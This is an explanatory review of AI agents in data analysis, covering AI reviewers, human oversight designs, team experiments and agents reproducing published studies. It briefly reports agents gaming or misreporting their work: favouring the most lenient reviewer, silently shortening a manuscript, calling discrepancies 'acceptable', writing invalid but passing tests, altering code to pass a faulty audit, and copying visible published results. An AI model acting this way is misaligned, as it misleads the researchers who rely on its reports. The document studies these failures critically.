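AI reviewers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI reviewers find in studies that evaluate public policies. On cases with a single error, the best models found about 30 percent of the errors in early 2025 and 99 percent in July 2026. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 results are invalid, suppose a reviewer raises no false alarms. If it finds 30 percent of the invalid results, about 15 percent of the results that pass are still invalid, which is above the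 10 percent threshold. If it finds 99 percent, about 0.25 percent are. Real reviewers do raise false alarms, and papers with several errors or unfamiliar ones may be harder to check.

Conferences and journals could make more use of such checks. Organisers of the AAAI-26 conference generated reviews of submissions with an AI system that used coding and web search tools. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that this system caught more planted errors than a language model working without it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) goes further and proposes that reviewers start from a summary that the journal generates by running the code. Authors could correct the code but not rewrite the summary to hide a weakness.

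A correct criticism helps only if it can change the outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two agents had six days to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave the most weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The experts rejected both of the agents' papers. By contrast, the harness of Acharya and colleagues prevents an agent from releasing a result that has failed a mandatory check, however the agent responds.

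### Errors that analyst and checker share

As with repeated runs of one model, agreement between an analyst and a checker is weak evidence that a result is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using their method before human review, not instead of it.

Shared mistakes can be common enough to reverse a release decision. Suppose an analyst overlooks a missing-value code in 20 of 100 analyses, and an inspector also overlooks it 20 percent of the time (the numbers are invented). If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 64 correct results and 4 wrong ones, so an agreed result has a 5.9 percent chance of being wrong. If the inspector instead repeats the mistake in 16 of the analyst's 20 faulty analyses and makes it in only 4 of the other 80, they agree on 76 correct results and 16 wrong ones, and the risk rises to 17.4 percent.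 If the highest acceptable risk is 10 percent, only the first system should release an agreed result. But the second system would look more reliable to anyone who measured only agreement, because its agreement rate is 92 percent and the first system's is 68 percent.

There is some evidence of shared errors in practice. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own workflows as reproducible more often than the other inspectors did, though GPT-4o and o3-mini showed no such bias. The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used was a Claude model, as were two of the four models it judged.

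Using a model from another company may help, but the two models may not be independent, because they learn from much of the same text and can receive the same faulty description of the data. Even a check without a language model can share an error with the analysis it checks. Acharya and colleagues note that their answer key and their workflows relied on the same copy of the published table, so a copying mistake would have gone unnoticed. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents a system for testing research claims in which AI agents reviewed almost everything, including the tests themselves. The tested papers' authors confirmed two errors that the system found, but no person checked its other verdicts, and the paper states that a pass does not certify a claim.

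Analysis scripts can be tested on data with a known answer, which avoids relying on a second model's judgement. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studied automated decisions in a game and a conveyor simulator, using analysis scripts written by agents. Each script first had to pass a test on positive and negative controls, which are data with and without the effect being studied. A separate program then compared every number in the paper with the logged files. The study's checks caught two errors: a statistic that included decisions it should have excluded, and a draft in which an agent had silently shortened the manuscript.

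For the savings question, a researcher could generate artificial survey records with a true difference of 3.5 BMI points, add some refusals coded as −1 and run the agent's script on them. If the script returns a negative difference, it has failed, even if another model has approved it. This test works only if the researcher knows that the real survey contains refusals and how it records them.

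## What human feedback corrects and what reviewers miss

A researcher may know how a survey records refusals, which is information no validator can get from the code. User moderation, the second safeguard that Majumder and colleagues asked for, is meant to bring such knowledge into the analysis. The term covers several activities, and people are much better at some of them than at others.

### Four kinds of input

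A person can set the goal, supply knowledge that nobody has written down, correct a run in progress, or approve the result.

Setting the goal includes defining the terms in the question. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives a made-up example. A company wants to know how many different products bought in November were returned, and an analyst asks an AI assistant how many "items" buyers returned. The assistant answers five, the number of units, but the company needed the number of products, which is two. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Gu and colleagues count this as the assistant's mistake, but "items" can mean units or products, and a more precise question would have prevented it.

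Unwritten knowledge is harder to give to an agent, because people seldom know which of their habits the agent lacks. The student behind the photoluminescence tool had never documented her routine and described it only when interviewed.

A user corrected DataVoyager, the 2024 prototype, partway through an analysis. Its task was to compare demographic groups, but it was starting again on multicollinearity, which it had just dealt with. Multicollinearity occurs when the predictors in a regression are so closely correlated that the regression cannot separate their effects. The user told the system to stop and look instead for "unique insights or challenges faced by different demographic groups".

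This correction required no special knowledge of the data, since anyone reading the transcript could see the agent repeating itself. A filter with the wrong boundary would have been much harder to spot. The user put the agent back on its topic but asked for any insight about any group, without giving a rule for what would count as a finding. That request could lead the agent to search through many subgroups and report a false positive.

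Approving a result is the hardest of the four tasks because the reviewer has to find a fault that may have left no sign. Most of the evidence on human oversight concerns this task.

### Intervention in LAMBDA

Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LAMBDA*, describe a data-analysis system with a defined place for human intervention. It has two agents, a programmer and an inspector, and works as follows:

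1. The programmer writes code from the user's request and a summary of the dataset, and the system runs it.
2. If the code crashes, the inspector reads the code and the error message and suggests a fix.
3. The programmer revises the code. The cycle repeats until the code runs or the agents reach a set number of attempts.
4. If the code still crashes, the user can edit it and run it directly.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with systems that run from start to finish without human involvement, where one misread instruction can mean repeating the whole process. They write that users can intervene at any stage. But the algorithm calls the inspector only after a crash, and it does not alert the user when code runs but gives a wrong answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 incomes, a script that averages the missing-value codes would run at the first attempt and return 49,400, so the inspector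 would not be called.

The user might still have a clue, because the summary that the programmer receives includes a statistical description of the data, which would normally show a maximum income of 999,996. This helps only if somebody looks at that number and finds it odd.

LAMBDA also has a knowledge base where users can store their own algorithms and models for the agents to use. This suits knowledge that a user can express as code, such as a short function that removes 999,996 from income columns, but someone has to think of writing that function first.

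### When a system should ask

DataVoyager's user had to notice the detour without help. Majumder and colleagues complain that such systems are "often not very proactive", but they do not say how a system should decide when to ask the user.

One approach is to compare costs, as in the rule for releasing results. Let q be the probability that the agent's preferred choice is wrong, e the probability that the user's answer would be wrong, L the cost of completing the analysis with a wrong choice, and A the cost of interrupting the user. Continuing without a question has an expected cost of qL. Asking has an expected cost of A + eL. The agent should therefore ask when

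q > A/L + e.

Suppose a wrong choice wastes 120 minutes, a question takes three minutes, and the user answers wrongly 5 percent of the time. The agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong is above 3/120 + 0.05, or 7.5 percent. For a chart label that takes two minutes to change, this threshold is above 100 percent, so the agent should never ask. If the user has to guess at a statistical question and is wrong 30 percent of the time, the threshold for the 120-minute mistake rises to 32.5 percent, and the agent gains little by asking.

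The agent does not know q, but it could draft its plan several times before running anything. If six drafts measure trading volume in dollars and four in shares, the question is ambiguous and the user should decide. This method would miss a mistake that every draft shares, like the injection-count error in the eye study.

A fixed stopping point is safer for decisions of that sort. The system could always show the user the exclusions and the model formula before it runs the main analysis, but each extra stop makes a busy user more likely to approve without reading.

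### How analysts check an answer

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts verify AI-generated analyses. Their prototype showed a plain-language explanation, commented code, summary charts, and sortable, filterable tables of the data after each step. The researchers prepared the analyses in advance and did not allow follow-up prompts, to observe checking separately from prompt writing.

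The analysts often began by checking what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they tended to shift to checking whether the data made sense. Each check helped with the other, since a table could clarify what a line of code did, and the code could explain a strange value in a table.

Starting with the procedure is a reasonable way to find a wrong step, but it offers less protection when the steps look right. "Average the income column" is a sound description of the income analysis, and 49,400 is a believable answer, so an analyst who checks the data only after something looks wrong may never open the table. Sorting it by income would put the twenty codes at the top. Checking the extreme values should therefore be routine.

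Long output from an agent is harder to check. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) observed people analysing data through a chat window. Conversations averaged 20 AI messages, and a typical response had 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. At that rate, a user has to follow about 480 lines of code in one session.

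Participants lost track of what the AI had assumed. They used 36 of roughly 300 prompts to correct wrong assumptions and another 57 for verification, such as asking whether the USA was missing from the data or only from the maps. Some wanted an undo button and, without one, asked the AI to ignore its earlier cleaning steps and start again.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two alternatives that display the assumptions separately from the code:

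- **Phasewise** presents the whole task in three parts. The user first edits the assumptions about each relevant column, then the plan, then the code.
- **Stepwise** divides the task into small goals. Each has its own assumptions and code, and the user can correct them before the system proposes the next goal.

With either design, an assumption such as "BMI has no missing values" would appear as a line of text. A user who knew about the −1 could edit that line without reading any code, and the system would regenerate whatever depended on it. Phasewise shows the whole plan early but gives the user a lot to read at once. Stepwise is easier to follow, but the user cannot see where the analysis is heading.

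The team compared both designs with an ordinary chat interface. All three systems used GPT-4 Turbo, and eighteen experienced Python users each completed two tasks with each system. Every task had two traps. In one, the researchers had made the capitalization in a column of themes inconsistent, so that a program would treat the same theme as two different ones.

Before the study, the team ran each task ten times on all three systems without a user's help, and every run failed. Evidently, the model did not notice the traps even when it wrote out its assumptions. Any benefit of the new designs therefore had to come from the person reading the assumptions.

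The conditions also made reviewing easier than it is in ordinary work. Participants knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their responsibility, and the experimenter explained the relevant columns. When a participant said they had a correct result, the experimenter checked it and could give up to two hints about what was still wrong, which a researcher working alone would not get.

### 103 teams checking published studies

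A larger experiment measured how many errors people find. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams, mostly of three people. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organisers chose 12 studies with errors they had already found but not made public.

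Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the code and data themselves. The events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the main models.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
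| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes.

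The evidence that AI-assisted teams find fewer major errors than human-only teams is weaker than the averages suggest. After adjusting for differences between teams, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, so much of the difference may come from them. The share of known errors missed was only 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

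By that second measure, the average team missed 85 percent of the known errors. The paper's regression estimates imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 percent, AI-assisted teams 82 percent and AI-led teams 93 percent.

Some of this may reflect the conditions of the study. The teams had other tasks to complete and unfamiliar studies to read. They also had no reward for finding more errors, since all participants became co-authors regardless of their results. A specialist checking a paper in their own field might do better. But reviewers do not always work in ideal conditions, and professional checking is expensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal.

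The AI-led results come from ChatGPT in 2024 and are a poor guide to current agents, but the result for human-only teams doesn't depend on a model, so it won't go out of date in the same way.

The experiment offers only hints about over-trust. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although their teams were no faster on average than those without it. They described giving it small jobs, such as writing routine code and finding files, while keeping control of the concepts. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt less responsible for the result when AI was involved. The data would look much the same as with over-trust, but the remedy might be to have reviewers sign the result rather than to show them evidence of the AI's errors.

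Some evidence from health care is more encouraging. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, though clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other. The paper also describes a randomised study of screening cancer patients for trials, in which people working with AI matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time.

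This suggests that a reviewer of a data analysis should form a rough expectation before reading the agent's answer. A reviewer who has already estimated a typical income at 30,000 has a reason to question an answer of 49,400.

### What a missed error means for the accepted results

Suppose an agent's report contains 100 claims and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the wrong claims and rejects no correct ones removes 12. Eight of the remaining 88 claims are still wrong, so the review lowers the error rate from 20 percent to 9.1 percent.

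The table compares this with other reviewers. The 22 percent comes from the human-only teams' approximate detection rate for known errors. The comparison is loose because finding a coding error in someone else's study differs from judging a claim in a report.

| Review | Wrong claims caught | Claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 12 | 88 | 8 (9.1%) |
| Catches 60%, but has time for only half the claims | 6 | 94 | 14 (14.9%) |
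| Catches 22% | 4.4 | 95.6 | 15.6 (16.3%) |
| Two independent reviewers, each catching 60% | 16.8 | 83.2 | 3.2 (3.8%) |

A reviewer's time matters almost as much as their skill. Checking 100 claims at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. A reviewer who can check only some of them should not pick at random. In the Kosmos audit, a reviewer with time for 19 statements would have encountered eight wrong ones by choosing the interpretations, compared with about four by choosing at random.

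The last row assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is more plausible if one reviewer reads the procedure and the other examines the data.

Real reviewers also reject correct work. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' study reported an average of 0.68 false errors each. If the reviewer in the first row also rejected one correct claim in ten, eight of the remaining 80 claims would be wrong, raising the error rate to 10 percent.

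Better agents make fewer wrong claims, but people may check less carefully when an agent is usually right. Suppose only five of the 100 claims are wrong and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 60 to 20 percent. Four of the 99 remaining claims are then wrong, or 4.0 percent. That is lower than the original 9.1 percent but higher than the 2.1 percent that would result if the reviewer stayed as careful as before. In this example, over-trust cancels only part of the improvement.

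### Eight research-software projects

The field report *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, published by OpenAI in July 2026) describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used coding agents to update, speed up or rewrite their own software. In seven of the eight, people put most of their effort into defining tests and interpreting discrepancies.

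In many of these projects, the old program's output served as the correct answer, which a new data analysis lacks. Philip Ewels had such a reference when he used an agent to build RustQC, which replaces 15 quality-control tools for genetic data. He compared its output with the original tools' output instead of reading the code line by line. The first version took days, and matching the original output took another month. The agent usually detected the remaining differences but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". On one large dataset, the finished program cut the running time from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes.

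Comparing outputs can miss errors in any output that nobody checks. Another team rewrote STAR, a program that matches fragments of RNA to places in a genome. On 10,000 yeast fragments, the new version agreed with the original more than 99.8 percent of the time on five chosen fields. Running it inside a full analysis pipeline exposed other faults, including an offset that doubled the reported average quality of the data. One recurring mistake was writing "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", the same kind of boundary error that dropped 184 eyes from the analysis in the clinical study.

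Tests can also be wrong. For a data-compression library called svb, the agent wrote tests that passed and looked plausible but were invalid. James Ferguson, who directed the work, caught the agent's incorrect methods by reading the code at each iteration. So Ewels's approach, which worked well with a trusted reference, would have been risky with tests the agent wrote itself.

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that scientists can test software for finding mutations. One audit of the program raised a false alarm. It checked whether fragments from the two strands of DNA were in balance, but it examined only a sample of the fragments, and the sampling procedure produced an imbalance. The agents responded by changing the program, even though it had not caused the imbalance.

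The developers concluded that someone has to establish whether the code or the test is at fault before changing either. They do not report who traced this fault, so their account is not evidence that only a person could have done it. It does show that asking an agent to make a failed check pass is dangerous, because the agent may damage a correct analysis if the check is wrong.

Some of HelixForge's early outputs were valid files but contained patterns that a trained geneticist could recognise as artificial, so the team added further audits to catch them. These audits automated unwritten knowledge of the kind the photoluminescence student had.

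Some errors escaped general inspection and required a specialised test to find. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes an agent that added new methods to bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics. In one method, the agent inverted a control parameter, so the program used 1/x instead of x. The team found a separate error only through simulation-based calibration.

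In that test, a researcher draws a true value from the model's prior distribution, simulates data from it and fits the model to those data. The researcher then draws many values from the fitted model and counts how many are below the true one. Over thousands of simulated datasets, each count should occur about equally often. In bayesm, higher counts occurred less often than lower ones, and the frequencies became roughly even after the team fixed the error. Earlier tests, which compared a few summary results, had not revealed the error.

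The agent working on HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA data, needed almost no human input after the first prompt. It built its own tests and made the program about 31 percent faster. The standard for correctness was unusually clear, because the new output had to match the old output byte for byte. Human review seems to matter most where nobody can specify the right output so exactly, as in most data analysis.

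The projects are not a representative sample. Li and colleagues collected the accounts after the projects were complete, from the people who did the work. OpenAI also sells one of the agents used. The report is more useful for showing how errors arise than for estimating how common they are.

Its account of progress suggests that some of the human work will shrink. In early 2025, Sergey Feldman tried to move MHCflurry, a program used in cancer research, to a different software library and gave up. A year later, Claude Code and Codex completed the move by taking turns as author and reviewer. Feldman thinks the task was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or its OpenAI equivalent. People still had to do a lot of questioning, and some AI reviews led to unnecessary code that contained new errors.

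### Corrections that favour one answer

Human feedback can also introduce bias. A user who corrects only unwelcome results can have an effect similar to that of the confirmatory prompts in earlier experiments, which openly asked for support for a hypothesis.

A user's corrections can bias a report even when each one is right. In the earlier example of a report with 20 wrong claims, ten might favour the user's hypothesis and ten count against it. If the user checks only the unfavourable claims and catches six of the wrong ones, fourteen wrong claims remain, ten for the hypothesis and four against. The errors cancelled out before the review, but the remaining ones favour the result the user hoped to find.

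The same could happen in the savings example. A researcher who expects people drawing down their savings to weigh more would be surprised by a difference of −2.2 BMI points, look into it and find the refusal coded as −1. If the refusal had belonged to a saver instead, it would have lowered the savers' average and exaggerated the expected difference, so the researcher would have had less reason to look.

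Repeated requests to "take another look" can also amount to p-hacking, even if the user does not intend it. A log that contains only the final code would omit the earlier attempts.

A system that retains feedback, as Majumder and colleagues wanted, saves the user from repeating a valid correction, but it can also carry a mistaken one into every later analysis. The system should therefore store a reason and a date with each correction, so that someone can undo a mistaken one and find the results it affected.

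Researchers can also remove much of this bias by approving a fixed analysis plan before they see any estimate. If they later find a fault, they can report the result before and after the correction, and apply the same check to results they were pleased to see.

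## What happens when agents repeat published studies

A published study provides a reference answer, which a new question lacks. Researchers have therefore given agents the data behind hundreds of published papers and compared the agents' results with the published ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because an agent can match a published number by analysing the data correctly, by remembering the paper from its training, or by luck. It can also miss the number because it made a mistake, the paper leaves out a step, the data have changed, or the published number is wrong.

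### Twelve answers to one question about the Milky Way

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study reported a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years) in the stars' distances from the centre. In every run, the agents found the study's main pattern, that these stars crowd towards the centre, but they did not match its numbers. The stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the original astronomers had used 18,000 to 20,000.

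The method description left three choices open. The agents could define the sample in three ways, include or exclude the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and correct or ignore a known offset in the telescope's measurements. The team ran all 12 combinations. All finished without an error and gave spreads from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One combination gave about 2.70.

The team had fixed the 12 combinations in advance and did not use the published value to choose among them. Even so, the match is weak evidence that the astronomers made the same three choices. If 12 estimates fell at random between 2.16 and 3.53, at least one would land within 0.05 of 2.70 about 60 percent of the time. Someone who had run only one combination would have reported a successful reproduction if it was the matching one, and probably a failure otherwise.

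The matching combination included the offset correction. The Gaia telescope measures parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, a unit of angle. A measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds puts a star 8 kiloparsecs away, but adding an offset correction of 0.02 reduces the distance to 1/0.145, or about 6.9 kiloparsecs.

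The 2022 paper states the 0.02 correction. The agents read it but did not connect it to the later calculation until the 12 results showed its effect. The mismatch was therefore partly the agents' fault, although the paper does not repeat the correction where it describes the calculation.

Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. In 11 of them, they found at least one point where an agent had to make a choice that the paper did not settle. They counted a paper even if the choice might have little effect on the result. Their own preprint has a similar gap, since it leaves the names, versions and settings of the models "to be completed at submission".

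### Papers with and without their code

Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex different amounts of documentation to measure how much it matters. The agents had to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policies, the same topic that the 73 human teams investigated.

Given only the methods text, the agents almost never reproduced a coefficient exactly, which meant matching its size, z-score and significance marker. Codex did so 1.1 percent of the time, and Claude Code averaged below 1 percent whenever it lacked the original code. The agents got the sign and significance right much more often, Claude Code in 68.6 percent of cases and Codex in 77.8 percent. Given the original code, both agents matched everything except one significance marker.

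The methods text was not enough because the paper and its supplement omit four decisions about the sample. One is how to treat the value 999,996, which the 1996 survey used for people who gave no household income. The others are how to treat self-employment among people outside the labour force, how to convert education codes from two survey years, and which country to use as the baseline. These decisions changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000. The authors' archived script specifies all four.

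The one remaining mismatch came from a misprint in the paper. The published table has two stars beside a coefficient whose z-score, 2.458, warrants only one under the table's legend. A correct analysis would therefore report one star, and an agent that reported two would probably have copied them.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested reproduction without the original code on a larger scale, using 48 social science papers that human checkers had already reproduced with that code. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables, and an agent then had to fill in the tables from the data. The results had to be hidden because agents that could see them in early trials often copied them.

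The three best agents got the sign right for about 85 to 91 percent of the coefficients. The best one, GPT-5.4 running in the program OpenCode, was within 1.96 standard errors of the original estimate more than 80 percent of the time. This standard is generous when the original estimate is imprecise. If a paper reports 0.50 with a standard error of 0.25, any estimate from 0.01 to 0.99 qualifies. The same model did worse in two other programs, so these rates describe the model and program together. A model that compared the agents' code with the original code attributed most failures to gaps in the papers' methods sections and fewer to the agents.

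### Twenty cancer studies

In medicine, missing data caused more failures than missing instructions. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built a benchmark called SEER-Repro from 20 papers that use SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's registry of cancer cases. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, each with a single target such as the mean age at diagnosis. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to reproduce each claim using the paper, the data and the registry's manuals.

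A number counted as "reproduced" if it was within 5 percent of the published one and as "close" if it was within 10 percent. The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4 percent) and came close on another 76. Its success rate ranged from 53 percent for a study of cervical cancer to 99.5 percent for one on bone tumours. The table lists the causes of the 420 failures.

| Cause | Claims | Share of failures |
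|---|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Errors by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Incomplete description of the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected errors in the grading | 20 | 4.8% |

Without the 251 claims that failed because of the data, the success rate would be 87.4 percent. Errors identified as the agent's affected only 2.2 percent of all claims. A model classified the failures, and the researchers reviewed its classifications against the saved evidence.

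The test is easier than it sounds, partly because the agent could read the published results, whereas Kohler and colleagues took care to hide them. The 5 percent margin is also wide for some quantities. If the published mean age at diagnosis is 63, an answer of 60 counts as a reproduction. So does a risk ratio of 0.99 when the published one is 1.04, although 0.99 indicates a slightly lower risk and 1.04 a slightly higher one.

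### 180 studies and a human comparison

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 180 studies published between 2009 and 2018 for *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each claim with its data and paper, and asked it to commit to one reasonable analysis. To compare studies that used different tests, they converted every result to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

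The agent analysed each study five times. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and checked whether the average was within 0.05 of the published value, or within a looser margin of 0.20. They also took a majority vote of the five analyses on whether the data supported the claim. To measure the effect of documentation, they repeated the test without the methods section, and again with only the abstract. The table omits eleven studies that never produced a usable estimate.

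| | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with full paper (169 studies) | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| Agent without methods section | 24% | 52% | – |
| Agent with abstract only | 22% | 46% | – |
| Agent on the 82 studies that people also reanalysed | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| Human analysts on the same 82 studies | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The last column is the least informative. The researchers based the claims on published findings, so a program that always answered "support" without opening the data would have matched nearly all of them, whereas an effect size is much harder to guess.

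Averaging can also hide disagreement between runs. If five runs give 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, their average is 0.30, which would count as recovering a published effect of 0.30, although four of the five runs differed from it by more than 0.05.

Some of the mismatches may come from the data rather than the agent. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the researchers used data that other teams had collected to replicate the study. In those cases, a different effect size may mean that the finding was weaker in the new sample. The agent did better on studies with the original data, which explains why it scored higher on the 82 studies in the human comparison.

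The human results came from 507 analysts who reanalysed 100 studies using any analysis they considered defensible, while the agent's instructions may have kept it closer to the published analysis. Its higher agreement with the papers therefore does not mean it was more accurate. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published values but only 0.11 with the human analysts' averages.

Removing the methods section made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the results of Alizadeh and colleagues, but their agents had to rebuild particular regressions, while this agent only had to test a claim in some reasonable way. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that once the agent finds one plausible way to connect the claim with the dataset, further detail has little influence. If so, even a careful methods section may not make an agent follow the analysis it describes.

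### Recall of published results

All 180 studies came out before the models' training ended, so the training data could have included them, a problem known as contamination. To check for recall, Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model each paper's reference and claim without any data and asked for the effect size. They flagged the studies where the answer was within 0.05 of the published value. Their results were largely the same after they accounted for these studies.

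That check can detect whether a model has memorized the published number, but not whether it has memorized the method. A model trained on the paper, or on discussions of its dataset, may have learned which variables to use even if it can't recall the result. It would then do better on the published study than on a new question, and its reproduction rate would overstate how well it analyses unfamiliar data.

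Some evidence suggests that agents do not simply recite published results from memory. Although Alizadeh and colleagues used a prominent study from 2014, their agents almost never produced its exact coefficients from the methods text. The agent in the eye study also reported its own count of eyes rather than the published count, which the model could recall.

A stronger test compares papers published before and after the end of a model's training. Kohler and colleagues designed one with five economics papers published before August 2025 and five published later. With five papers in each group, only a very large difference between the groups would be distinguishable from the ordinary variation between papers.

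### A multiverse analysis by separate agents

An agent may reproduce a number correctly even though the conclusion depends on one debatable choice by the original authors. A multiverse analysis tests for this by running many combinations of defensible choices. After their pilot with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao designed a version for published papers, called agentic multiverse analysis. Independent agents in the pilot had mostly rediscovered the same few options, so here a single agent lists the options and others judge and test them:

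1. An agent records the paper's main claim, and a person reviews this record. A second agent reproduces the main estimate from the authors' materials, and the process stops if it fails.
2. Another agent lists the analytic choices and the options for each. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A validation agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also selects a grid of specifications and decides how to calculate p-values, before anyone has estimated an alternative.
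4. An implementation agent writes and runs a script for the whole grid.
5. A review agent checks the script and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
6. Two more agents compare the most influential choices with what the authors wrote about them and assemble a report from the script's output.

No agent checks its own work. The review in step 5 caught errors that would have produced believable numbers. For example, the real effect had leaked into one script's placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. The review agents found such problems before the human reviewers of the same files did.

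Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten papers from a management journal, labeled A to J to protect the authors. The median was $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The agents reproduced all ten main estimates, but Gao and Xiao had selected only papers whose shared data and documentation made this possible.

A conclusion "survives" in a specification if the estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. The table shows how often this happened. The last column comes from a second run of the entire procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, instead of the Claude models.

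| Paper | Same sign | Conclusion survives | Survives with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F (main analysis) | 100% | 67% | – |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. In Paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the authors calculated uncertainty as if smaller units within an area provided independent evidence. When the agents treated each area as one unit, the p-value for the authors' specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150, while the estimated effect stayed about the same size.

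Paper E had a more serious problem. Its groups received a treatment at different times, and the original method compared later groups with groups that had already received it. Without those comparisons, most estimates had the opposite sign. Paper A's result held up better. All 216 specifications produced an effect in the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size.

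A survival rate can also make a conclusion look stronger than it is. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but in 90 of them the supposed effect also appeared before the treatment. In five of the ten papers, the authors stated that a particular choice or diagnostic check raised no problem, but their own data contradicted them.

### Robustness in cancer and finance research

Liu and colleagues ran a robustness test on the 579 SEER findings that their agent had fully reproduced. Six set-ups, built on four models, proposed alternative choices and ran them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored each change in the results from 1 to 9. For 55 findings (9.5 percent), at least one alternative scored 7 or more, which meant it appeared to undermine or seriously qualify a main conclusion. Only 14 of the 55 were flagged by more than one set-up, so the list depended heavily on which set-up ran the test.

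A coauthor with medical expertise and knowledge of SEER studied ten flagged cases with high scores and concluded that nine did not establish an important change; the tenth needed further review. One of the nine had the maximum score of 9. In that case, the original study found no significant improvement in survival from bone sarcoma after the 1990s. An agent selected patients by a different set of codes, which added 3,974 records, and then found an improvement. The expert judged that the extra records changed the group of patients under study, so the agent's selection was probably worse than the original.

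Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the papers are highly robust. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of the flagged ones, finding one unresolved would be compatible with a true unresolved share of anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The reviewer also helped write the study, and nobody tested the 322 findings that the agent had not fully reproduced.

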